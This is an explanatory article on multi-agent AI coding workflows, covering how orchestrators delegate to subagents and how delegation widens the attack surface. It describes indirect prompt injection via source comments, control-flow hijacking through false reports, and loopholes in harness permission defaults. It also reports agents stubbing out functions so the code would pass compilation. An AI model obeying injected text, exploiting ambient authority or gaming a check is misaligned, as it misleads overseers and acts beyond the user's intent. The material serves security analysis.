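# Multi-agent AI workflows in software development: what orchestrators trust and how delegation changes the attack surface

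## How an orchestrator divides work among AI agents

In a multi-agent workflow, several AI agents share one programming task. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can open and edit files and run commands as well as write text. The orchestrator, which is either one of the agents or an ordinary program, splits the task, assigns the parts and decides what to do with the results. Agents that receive a part and report back are called subagents. A delegation chain is the series of hand-offs from a person to an orchestrator and then to one or more levels of subagents. The workflow's security depends on its trust assumptions, which are the things its design relies on without checking. Most of these concern what one agent writes to another and how far the recipient acts on it.

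### The agent loop and the program around it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt that contains instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model can reply with a final message, which ends the turn, or request a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the program appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of these rounds. The model keeps no memory between queries, so everything it needs to know about the task must fit in the prompt, whose maximum length is the context window. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven use a plain loop of this kind as their main control structure.

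Each piece of the prompt carries a message role, a label that indicates where the text came from and how far the model should obey it. Bolin gives four roles in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. The system and developer roles hold the rules of whoever built and configured the product. The user role holds the person's requests, and the assistant role holds the model's earlier replies. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority, a rule that OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Chain of Command. Tool output enters as a separate kind of item, and many models have a tool role for it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the convention that a model should take such text into account but never obey it. However, a role doesn't always identify who wrote the text. For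 example, Codex CLI itself writes a user-role message that describes the working directory.

A harness is the program around a model. It builds the model's context, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. Codex CLI and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are both harnesses. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of Python and gives the model one tool, a command shell. Codex has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Eight of the eleven support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

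An orchestration framework, such as LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, is a software library that developers use to build systems of several agents, whereas a harness is the program they work in. Barbaste and colleagues found no general-purpose framework in the runtime of any harness they studied, so results from an experiment on CrewAI or AutoGen may not apply to Claude Code or Codex. Barbaste and colleagues also use "orchestrator" only for software that coordinates whole harnesses, while security researchers use it for any agent or program that divides a task.

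### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer maintains a payment program, and a test that checks a refund's total has started to fail. The developer asks a coding agent, the orchestrator, to fix it. The orchestrator can call on three subagents: a reader, which may search and open files; a patcher, which may also edit them; and a runner, which may run commands so that it can execute the tests. The developer has set the session to edit project files and run commands without asking each time. The agents then pass text to one another as follows.

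| From and to | What the text contains | Who wrote it | Role at the receiving end | Permissions in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to orchestrator | A request to fix the failing test | The developer | User | The developer's session |
| Orchestrator to reader | Which test fails and what to find out | The orchestrator | User | The session's, cut down to searching and reading |
| Repository to reader | Source files, tests, comments | Anyone who has contributed to the project | Tool | As above |
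| Reader to orchestrator | The likely cause | The reader | Tool | The developer's session |
| Orchestrator to patcher | Which function to change, and why | The orchestrator, largely from the reader's report | User | The session's, cut down to reading and editing |
| Patcher to orchestrator | A summary of the edit | The patcher | Tool | The developer's session |
| Orchestrator to runner | Which tests to run | The orchestrator | User | The session's, cut down to running commands |
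| Test program to runner | Test results and error messages | The test code and whatever it calls | Tool | As above |
| Runner to orchestrator | Whether the tests pass | The runner | Tool | The developer's session |
| Orchestrator to developer | Cause, change and result | The orchestrator | Assistant | None needed |

An orchestrator delegates through a tool call. Its model names a subagent and writes a task message, and the harness starts a second loop with its own context. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the Claude Code manual page for this feature, lists what that context contains: a system prompt from a definition file prepared in advance, followed by the orchestrator's task message, the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the repository's state. Only a special kind of subagent, called a fork, inherits the developer's conversation. Any other subagent receives the orchestrator's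 version of the request, in the position where the developer's own words would appear in a single-agent session.

The reading subagent opens the test and follows it to a function that adds up refunds. The function rounds each item before adding, while the test expects one rounding at the end. The subagent reports this in a few sentences, and the files it opened stay in its own context. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, which is a large part of the appeal of subagents, but the orchestrator cannot compare the report with the files unless it opens them itself.

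The orchestrator now writes to the patcher agent, and most of what it writes comes from the reader agent. The orchestrator received that text in the tool role, as information to consider, but the patcher receives it in the user role, as instructions to follow. This change happens even when there is no attacker. Anthropic describes chains of subagents this way, with the orchestrator passing relevant context from each one to the next.

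The patcher changes two lines, and the runner runs the tests and reports that they pass. The orchestrator merges the three reports into one message, so the developer reads a summary of the runner's summary of the test output.

All of this work runs on the developer's authority. None of the three subagents has its own account or password. Each subagent can use only the tools its definition allows, and the harness checks every tool call against the rules of the developer's session. Where those rules require approval, the harness asks the developer.

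### Arrangements of agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) models a multi-agent system as a directed graph, MAS = (A, C), where A is the set of agents and C is the set of connections through which one agent's output can lead another to act. Systems differ in which connections exist and in who chooses which one to follow next.

In a fixed-order workflow, the programmer chooses the sequence of agents in advance. The reader, patcher and runner take their turns, and no agent's report can change which one runs next. Agentless, one of the systems in Rombaut's study, works in a fixed order. It locates a bug, generates repairs and then ranks them, with no feedback loop. Triedman and colleagues examine a version in which the agents take turns in a repeating cycle.

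A central orchestrator, like the one in the failing-test example, chooses the next agent based on the reports so far. If the runner finds that the patch has broken a different test, the orchestrator can send the reader out again. Triedman and colleagues divide the information that agents send back into data, meaning the content an agent produces, and metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. The reader's account of the rounding mistake is data, while a note that it could not open a file is metadata. Both arrive as text, but metadata directly influences which agent acts next.

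A central orchestrator can also keep a task ledger, a record of the plan and its progress that is separate from the agents' exchanges. Magentic-One, a Microsoft system, repeatedly consults such a ledger to keep the work on track. A two-line fix hardly needs a ledger, but in a job that lasts for hours, it helps the orchestrator notice when work has stalled. However, an entry based on a false report can cause errors in every later step.

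Peer agents can message one another without going through an orchestrator. The runner could tell the patcher directly that the refund test still fails. An orchestrator with three subagents needs three two-way links, while four peers can use up to six. No single peer sees all the traffic. In Claude Code, a subagent that has the messaging tool receives a list of the other named agents in the session and can write to them. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for connecting agents, including those from different makers.

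Practical systems mix these arrangements. A Claude Code subagent can start its own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. The reader agent could therefore act as an orchestrator and start a helper for each suspicious file, which would lengthen the delegation chain.

The earliest well-known multi-agent coding systems copied the division of labor in a human software company. MetaGPT (2023) gave its agents roles such as product manager, architect and engineer. In ChatDev, developed by a separate group the same year, role-playing agents built programs through a series of chats. AutoGen, also from 2023, provided a general framework for agents to work together through conversation. Current coding harnesses have mostly dropped the company roles and instead provide delegation as another tool an agent can call. Rombaut found the same trend in open-source coding agents.

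### How outside text acquires authority

Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an agent reads, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In the failing-test example, an outside contributor could leave a source-file comment addressed to any AI agent that reads it. When the reader opens the file for its task, the comment enters its context along with the code. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the agent itself.

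In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains why prompt injection is hard to eliminate. In SQL injection, text an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with queries that keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whether that text is an instruction or a line of code. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have the kind of complete fix that SQL injection has.

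Message roles are the usual attempt to supply the missing boundary, and Ye and colleagues measured how well models keep track of them. They wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained a classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which label was present. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, the classifier gave passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any labels and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text, so style outweighed the label. The same measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model confused roles least to 70% where it confused them most.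 A tool label on the reader's report is therefore a hint to the orchestrator's model, and a weaker one than the system's designers assume.

A second difficulty is the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

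Hardy traced the fault to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler acted partly for the user and partly for the system, and it had no way to specify which authority to use for which file. Tymshare's engineers added a command to switch between the two authorities, but they soon had programs that needed more than two.

The runner is in the same position as the compiler. It can run commands on the developer's machine, which may also hold the keys for publishing the program, while the outside contributor cannot. Suppose the reader's report includes the contributor's text as a supposed step toward fixing the test. If the orchestrator passes that step on, the runner carries it out with the developer's authority, even though every agent has worked as designed.

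Triedman and colleagues also make this connection to Hardy's problem. They say the subagents pass along a stranger's request in a form that looks like the output of a trusted agent. They call the resulting attack control-flow hijacking, which changes which agent the orchestrator calls next and what it asks that agent to do. Here the orchestrator would call the runner when the work needed only the patcher. A false status report can be enough to cause this, and in their experiments such attacks succeeded even where the individual agents resisted ordinary prompt injection.

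David C is less hopeful than Hardy was. Programmers who see the problem can make a conventional program separate its sources of authority, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" because everything reaches it in one stream. On that view, designers should limit what a confused agent can do, and its permissions matter more than the wording of its instructions.

One weakness of permissions is ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to doors without keys that open automatically for the right people. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks to open a file without presenting any credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

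The patcher also has ambient authority. Its task concerns one function in one file, but the session permits edits anywhere in the project. If the patcher tries to edit the script that publishes new releases, the harness allows it, because the harness checks only whether the session may edit project files, not whether the task calls for the edit.

Hardy favors an alternative called a capability, as do Miller and colleagues. A capability both identifies a resource and gives access to it. The orchestrator would give the patcher a capability for the refund file but nothing that gave it access to the release script. Under a rule called attenuation, an agent can narrow the authority it delegates but never widen it. The patcher could let a helper edit the refund file, or only read it. In the object-capability systems that Miller and colleagues describe, a program cannot pass on access it does not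 hold.

### What a delegating system takes on trust

A system that delegates work may accept the orchestrator's instructions, the subagents' reports, and each agent's identity and permissions without checking them.

When the patcher receives an instruction to change the refund function, it cannot tell from the message alone whether the developer wanted the change, the orchestrator misread the request, or the idea came from a comment that the reader agent copied. Claude Code's subagents treat messages from the agent that launched them as normal task instructions, but those messages don't count as the developer's approval when the harness requires it.

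The orchestrator relies on the agent that runs the tests to report whether they pass. That agent may have run one test and skipped the rest, or text in the test output may have misled it. Claude Code adds a header to reports stating that instructions and claims of approval inside them carry no authority from the user. The header does not cover false statements of fact, so the orchestrator may still act on a false report that all tests pass.

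Orchestrators usually identify agents by name. Two definition files can both use the name "runner", or a new agent can take the name of one that has finished, so a message may reach the wrong agent. The recipient also needs to know who sent a message, and the sender's own statement is weak evidence unless the harness confirms it.

An agent's permissions are easy to misjudge because people infer them from its job. Anthropic's manual describes a sample code reviewer as read-only. The reviewer's definition leaves out the editing tools but includes the command shell, which can also write to files wherever the session's rules let the command run. An agent meant only to read could therefore change files if a developer gave it the same tools.

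## Usage records and benchmarks: how far multi-agent coding has spread and what it gains

Surveys often combine the use of AI coding tools with the use of orchestrators and subagents. The first is weak evidence of the second, because a developer can use a coding agent every day without that agent ever delegating to another. Performance results for one kind of task also may not apply to another, since a group of agents that does well at research can do worse than a single agent at programming.

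### What the adoption figures count

In January 2026 Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, announced that its customers' use of multi-agent systems had grown 327% in four months. Its report *State of AI Agents* (2026) draws on anonymized records from more than 20,000 organizations, including over 60% of the Fortune 500. These records are better evidence than a survey of intentions because they show what customers did on the platform. But they cover only Databricks customers, and SiliconANGLE, in *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026), cautions against generalizing from them to all businesses.

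The 327% increase appears to rest on a single product, Supervisor Agent, with which customers build systems where one agent coordinates others. Databricks launched it in July 2025, and the company's usage data run from July to October, so the growth is measured from the product's launch. Databricks gives no starting number, so usage could have risen, for example, from 100 customers to 427 or from 1,000 to 4,270. It is also unclear whether the figure counts customers or agents, since Databricks generally counts active customers but its chart of agent products counts agents. By October, Supervisor Agent accounted for 37% of the usage of Agent Bricks, the company's set of four agent-building tools.

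Little of this seems to be software development. Databricks' list of the 15 most common uses of AI on its platform includes market intelligence, predictive maintenance and customer support, but not programming. In its example of a multi-agent system, a financial firm uses agents to work out what a client wants, retrieve documents and check compliance. Technology companies built nearly four times as many multi-agent systems as any other industry, but that count is grouped by the customer's industry, not by what the systems do. Market intelligence was the most common use at technology companies too.

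Databricks' closest measure of programming is a count of new databases on Neon, a database service it owns. AI agents created 0.1% of them in October 2023 and 80% in October 2025. This is a large change in who does a routine development job, but it doesn't measure delegation between agents, because a single agent can create a database.

Another figure from the same report changed meaning when SiliconANGLE wrote that 19% of the organizations had deployed agents at scale. In Databricks' own text, the 19% covers organizations that have deployed agents at all, mostly to a limited extent, and appears to come from research by MIT Technology Review.

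Figures for coding tools are much larger. *How Codex is built*, an article from February 2026, reports that more than a million developers use Codex each week and that usage has grown fivefold since the start of January. That total includes anyone who opens Codex once in a week, whether or not a second agent takes part. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, based partly on a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, describes a move toward "multi-stage workflows", but one agent can carry out many stages, so the phrase doesn't establish multi-agent use either. The share of coding sessions in which one agent launches another would be more useful for studying delegation, but none of these figures measures it.

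### How delegation became a standard feature

The products' history is clearer than their usage figures. In May 2025 GitHub released a cloud-based coding agent, which Microsoft then tried on the code of .NET, its software platform. When an agent works in the background, more time passes between a person's request and the next check on the work. Such an agent doesn't require subagents, but it makes subagents more practical because nobody is waiting at the keyboard for each step.

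Willison (2025) reported in a blog post that he had reverse engineered Claude Code and found that, by June 2025, it was already passing certain code-research tasks to a subagent through a tool call. He had doubted the value of multi-agent systems until he read *How we built our multi-agent research system*, Anthropic's account of a more elaborate one. It describes a lead agent that plans a search, launches three to five subagents at once and combines what they find. In that version, the lead agent waited for all its subagents to finish and could not redirect them while they worked.

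A year later, developers could run far larger groups of agents. Claude Code gained dynamic workflows, loops that assign queued tasks to many agents. The orchestrator in these workflows is closer to an ordinary program than to a manager agent that decides each next step, although a developer can ask an agent to write or change the loop.

Harnesses still differ widely in how much orchestration they support. Barbaste and colleagues found that, as of July 2026, Aider had none by design, while Claude Code, at the other extreme, had nested subagents. OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable components. Databricks' Omnigent coordinates eleven vendors' harnesses and has no editing loop of its own. In such a system, the orchestrator depends on reports from harnesses whose permission rules other companies wrote.

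### A large multi-agent project: the Bun port

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun in May 2026 shows what a large group of coding agents can do and how much supervision it needs. Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, consisted of about 535,000 lines of Zig code. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the work took 11 days from start to merge. He has an interest in the result, which he discloses. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

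Before launching dozens of agents, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and had Claude write the conclusions into a porting guide. Agents then analysed how long each piece of data must stay in memory and recorded the answers in a second shared file. He tried the process on three source files before applying it to all 1,448.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows over the 11 days, with up to four running at once and 16 agents in each, or about 64 agents at the peak. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers received the changed code without the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong. This removes one assumption of ordinary delegation, that the reviewer can trust the writer's account of the work. One reviewer caught code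 that the compiler had accepted but that would have freed a block of memory while a library was still using it.

About two minutes into the full run, the agents began disrupting one another. One set aside uncommitted changes in the shared copy of the code. Agents then ran a command that restored set-aside changes and another that discarded uncommitted work. This required no attacker, because each agent had ambient authority over a folder that the others were using, and a command that would be harmless for an agent working alone affected everyone's files. Separate copies for all the agents would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided the agents among four copies and told them not to run such commands.

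That ban was an instruction, which the agents could in principle ignore. Parts of the test suite start thousands of processes or fill gigabytes of disk, so Sumner wanted stronger isolation there and used the operating system to limit memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Another problem was how agents interpreted tasks. When Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. An orchestrator that checked only whether the code compiled would have accepted the result. Sumner changed the instructions and told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

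The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which did not depend on any agent's report. The suite had more than a million assertions and was written in TypeScript, so it could also test the Rust version. Sumner merged the code after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. He had spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows, reading their output and revising the loops when something went wrong.

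The job used 5.9 billion new input tokens, 72 billion input tokens read from a cache and 690 million output tokens, which cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. By July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that worked before the port and broke because of it. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which a line-by-line comparison can easily miss.

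Bun was unusually well suited to a multi-agent port because the old program defined the correct behavior, the work was split into 1,448 files, and tests could check the result. The project shows that a supervised group of agents can finish such a job. Nobody ran the same port with one agent, though, so it is unknown how much of the speed came from delegation and how much from the model.

### Research tasks: large gains and large token bills

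Anthropic tested its multi-agent research system against a single agent on the same tasks, using models from 2025. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answers by dividing the companies among subagents, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

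The advantage came mainly from using more tokens. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The company's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, nearly four times the figure for a single agent. A single agent given more tokens and context might therefore achieve some of the 90.2% gain.

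Parallel work also saves time. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries by launching subagents together and letting each make several tool calls at once. Users who need an answer quickly may accept the extra token use even if the answer is no better.

Early versions of the system delegated badly, and some launched 50 subagents for simple queries. When the lead agent gave brief instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic improved delegation by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format and clear limits on its task, and by adding rules for how many subagents to use for a query.

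Anthropic was already doubtful about applying the design to programming. It noted that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research tasks do, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Agents may have become better at coordinating since 2025, but the limit on parallel work comes from the tasks themselves, so a better model would not remove it.

### One agent or several on an equal budget

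*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of organizing agents into groups from the effect of using more computing. It compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six benchmarks and kept the tools, task prompts and total computing budget the same, so each member of a group had fewer steps than the single agent. The revised study covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, with nine OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models from 2025 or earlier.

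The groups differed in who communicated with whom. In a centralized group, an orchestrator assigned work and reviewed the results. In an independent group, agents worked without contact, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. Other groups had peers that debated directly, or combined an orchestrator with peers. The table gives the single agent's average success rates and the relative change for two kinds of group.

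| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Central orchestrator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
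| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |

The finance tasks divided naturally. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In the PlanCraft tasks, each step set up the next. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. The centralized group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed doing separately. Their messages used up a budget that could have gone to reasoning.

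On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to everyday programming, all four kinds of group did worse than one agent. The hybrid lost 2.1% and the debating peers 5.4%. These losses are uncertain because Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and arrangement. With eight models, that is 160 attempts per arrangement, so the centralized group's loss amounts to two or three solved tasks. The independent agents' loss, about a dozen tasks, is harder to attribute to chance. The safer conclusion is that coordination brought no gain on bug fixing.

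Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They derive it from a regression, a statistical formula fitted to all 260 results. In simplified form, the part that concerns the number of agents is

effect of more agents ∝ 0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate on a standardized scale. The effect turns negative when P exceeds 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, which corresponds to a raw success rate of about 45%. The 0.236 is statistically solid, so extra agents do seem to help less as the single agent improves. But the 0.040 is indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, and the exact threshold depends on it. Terminal-Bench also fits poorly. A single agent succeeded on only 34% of its tasks, well below the threshold, and a central orchestrator still made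 the result much worse.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized groups 4.4 times, a difference they attribute to the orchestrator's review. They estimated these multiples from the agents' logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The comparison still supports having an orchestrator check results before combining them, provided it examines the work and doesn't merely accept the agents' reports.

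### Newer models in a working harness

Those tests used older models, and current agents may coordinate better. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with groups of agents in the Codex CLI harness, using two 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. The single agent used Codex in its normal form. The groups used three published methods for dividing tasks and SAIGE, a method the paper introduces. Groups had at most four agents, and subagents could not launch further subagents.

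Two of the four benchmarks involve programming. Terminal Bench 2.1 contains difficult command-line tasks, and in NL2Repo an agent must write an entire repository from a requirements document. The other two cover research reports and everyday office requests. The range in the table runs from the worst to the best of the three published methods.

| Benchmark | Model | One agent | Three published methods | SAIGE |
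|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| NL2Repo | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
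| AgentIF-OneDay | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

On both programming benchmarks, all three published methods scored below the single agent with both models. SAIGE roughly matched the single agent by delegating only where it predicted the work would divide cleanly, so its benefit for programming was mostly in avoiding lower scores. On research and office tasks, most of the methods beat the single agent, and SAIGE gained up to 18 points.

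The four methods don't include the delegation features built into Codex or Claude Code, so the results don't measure those features directly. Researchers who did not design SAIGE also need to confirm its advantage. The finding on programming does agree with that of Kim and colleagues, who used different models and methods.

### Why searches divide more easily than edits

Yuan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating a task as a graph. Each step an agent takes is a point, and a line joins two steps if the later one depends on the earlier one, meaning that deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would noticeably lower the expected value of the later action. Some lines are bridge edges, which means that removing one would split the graph into separate pieces. A bridge edge is a good place to delegate because only one result has to cross it.

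Splitting a task between agents helps because each agent has a shorter history to process. A model processes its whole context at each step, so the total grows faster than the number of steps. If every step adds c tokens, the total history processed over T steps is cT(T − 1)/2. One agent taking 40 steps processes 780c tokens of history, while two agents taking 20 steps each process 190c each, or 380c in total. If the second agent needs one c-token result from the first and keeps it in context for all 20 of its steps, that adds 20c. The new total of 400c is about half the single agent's total.

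The saving shrinks as the parts become more connected. If the second agent needs all 20 of the first agent's results from the start, carrying them adds 400c and brings the total back to 780c. The formula leaves out the work of writing and interpreting messages, so in practice the group's total would be higher. It also ignores context compression, which reduces a single agent's total when its history is long.

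In the refund example from the previous section, subagents could easily divide the search for every place where the payment program rounds an amount. Each could search different folders and return a list, and no list would affect another. Changing how the whole program rounds money is harder to divide. An edit to a shared function may change what its callers must do, and two agents can make changes that are each reasonable but fail together. The editing agent needs to know what the searching agent learned, including details that didn't seem important enough to report.

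Yuan and colleagues found fewer bridge edges in their runs of programming tasks than in those of research and office tasks. This explains the results after the fact, and a stronger test would use the graph to predict which new tasks should be shared. An orchestrator's problem is harder still, because it must predict the bridges before the work is done. On the office tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SAIGE's predictions scored 0.66 on a scale where 1 means it found every bridge and invented none. Invented bridges did more serious damage than missed ones, since a subagent could end up waiting for information that never arrived.

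### What additional agents cost

The number of extra tokens that coordination requires varies widely. On Terminal Bench 2.1, the three published methods that Yuan and colleagues tested used 12% to 43% more input tokens than one agent and solved fewer tasks. Kim and colleagues estimate that groups need 1.6 to 6.2 times a single agent's tokens to reach the same performance. The overhead ranged from 58% for independent agents to 285% with a central orchestrator and 515% for the hybrid.

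More agents and deeper delegation also failed to help when Yuan and colleagues tested them on the research and office benchmarks, where subagents had been useful. SAIGE did best with a limit of four agents. Raising the limit to six lowered its office-task score from 71.8 to 64.0 and nearly doubled its token use. With the limit still at four, letting subagents launch two further levels of helpers lowered the score to 63.2.

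*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) gives a higher optimum of about eight agents for building applications, but it uses a different measure. Tokens per agent are lowest at about eight agents, while the total, which determines what the work costs, keeps rising as more agents join. If four agents used 100,000 tokens each and eight used 90,000 each, the larger group would use fewer tokens per agent but 720,000 in total instead of 400,000.

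### The case for staying with one agent

For an ordinary bug fix, the evidence favors a single agent. The same agent reads the failing test, edits the function and checks the test output, so no details are lost in summaries between those steps. Using one agent also costs less. Delegation adds reports and instructions that someone must verify or take on trust, and it did not improve results on the programming benchmarks.

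A simple program around the model, without subagents, can be enough for good results on SWE-bench Verified. Barbaste and colleagues point out that Mini-SWE-Agent has no orchestration, yet its reported scores on that benchmark are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. Each system's developers reported their own scores, with different models and at different dates, so the comparison can't rank the systems.

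The argument has limits because these benchmarks mostly score whether the final answer is correct and don't score speed, while a company that needs to convert 1,448 files may care more about time than tokens. Most benchmark tasks are also much smaller than the Bun port, which would have overflowed any single context many times over. A single agent can work through a large job in stages, but it must then summarize its earlier work, so it faces some of the same loss of detail as a group.

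Review is another reason to use a second agent. In the Bun port, Sumner separated reviewers from writers because he expected an agent that had written code to favor accepting it. A reviewer needs to see the changed code and perhaps the original, but doesn't need permission to edit either. A developer could have one agent do the whole refund fix and give a second agent only the finished patch to criticize. This keeps the dependent steps together and leaves the reviewer free to disagree with the writer's account.

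## What documentation and source code show about default trust

Claude Code gives a reviewer agent tools to edit files and run commands unless the agent's definition excludes them, even though an agent that only criticizes a finished patch needs neither. Defaults like this determine what agents trust before anyone configures anything, and a system's manual or source code usually shows them. They change quickly, so each finding needs a version or a date.

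### What a Claude Code subagent inherits

Anthropic's manual page on subagents, as it stood in late November 2026, covers versions of Claude Code up to 2.1.314. A subagent definition needs only a name and a description. If it doesn't list tools, the subagent inherits the main conversation's tools, including those from MCP servers, except for a few that Claude Code removes from every subagent, such as the tool for asking the developer a question. Subagents run in the background by default, where they keep every MCP tool but only about twenty built-in tools, including the command shell, file editing and web access. A reviewer subagent with a two-line definition could therefore edit the release script if the session's rules allowed it, but it could not ask the developer whether a strange instruction was genuine.

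A subagent's definition can list allowed or forbidden tools, and the harness enforces both lists. However, Claude Code ignores field names it doesn't recognize and reports no error in the session, so a misspelled field name leaves the subagent with every tool it would have inherited without the restriction. When a whole session runs as a custom agent, that agent's definition can also list the kinds of subagent it may launch. The same list has no effect in a subagent's definition, so a subagent that can delegate can launch any kind the session's settings don't forbid.

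Claude Code's optional memory field lets a subagent keep notes between conversations. Setting it also enables the tools for reading, writing and editing files, even if the subagent's author meant it to be read-only. At the start of each run, Claude Code copies up to 200 lines of the notes into the subagent's system prompt. Anthropic recommends storing the notes with the project, where colleagues can share them through version control. Text from a repository can then enter the system prompt, which carries more authority than the developer's own messages.

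Besides its tools, each subagent has a permission mode, which controls when the harness prompts for approval. The main conversation's mode determines whether the subagent's own setting applies.

| Main conversation | Subagent |
|---|---|
| Skips permission prompts, accepts edits automatically, or lets a classifier decide ("auto mode") | Same mode, whatever its definition says |
| Plans only, without editing | Same mode |
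| Asks for approval, or refuses whatever lacks advance approval | The mode in its definition, though it can't skip permission prompts |

These rules fall short of attenuation, under which authority can only narrow as it passes down the chain. If the developer in the refund example approves every edit by hand, a definition can still set the patcher to accept edits automatically, which gives it more freedom than the session that launched it. Since version 2.1.267, a definition can no longer switch off all prompts in this way. Conversely, if the developer has switched prompts off for the session, a definition can't switch them back on for one risky subagent. The definition's author can still shorten that subagent's tool list, and rules that forbid a particular command apply to every subagent.

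Approvals can also spread from one agent to others. When a background subagent needs permission, the prompt appears in the main session with the subagent's name. If the developer chooses an answer that lasts beyond that call, it applies to the whole session, so permission the developer meant only for the runner also covers any other agent with a command shell.

Claude Code runs some checks on what subagents return. Before the orchestrator reads a subagent's final report, the harness scans it for text that imitates harness output and inserts a backslash so that the imitation reads as ordinary text. It also adds a warning line if the report mentions settings that turn off permission prompts. The scan never deletes or rewords anything, and it doesn't judge whether the content is malicious. A report that falsely says the refund test passes would go through unchanged. In auto mode, the classifier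 does a broader check by reviewing both the subagent's work and its report before delivery.

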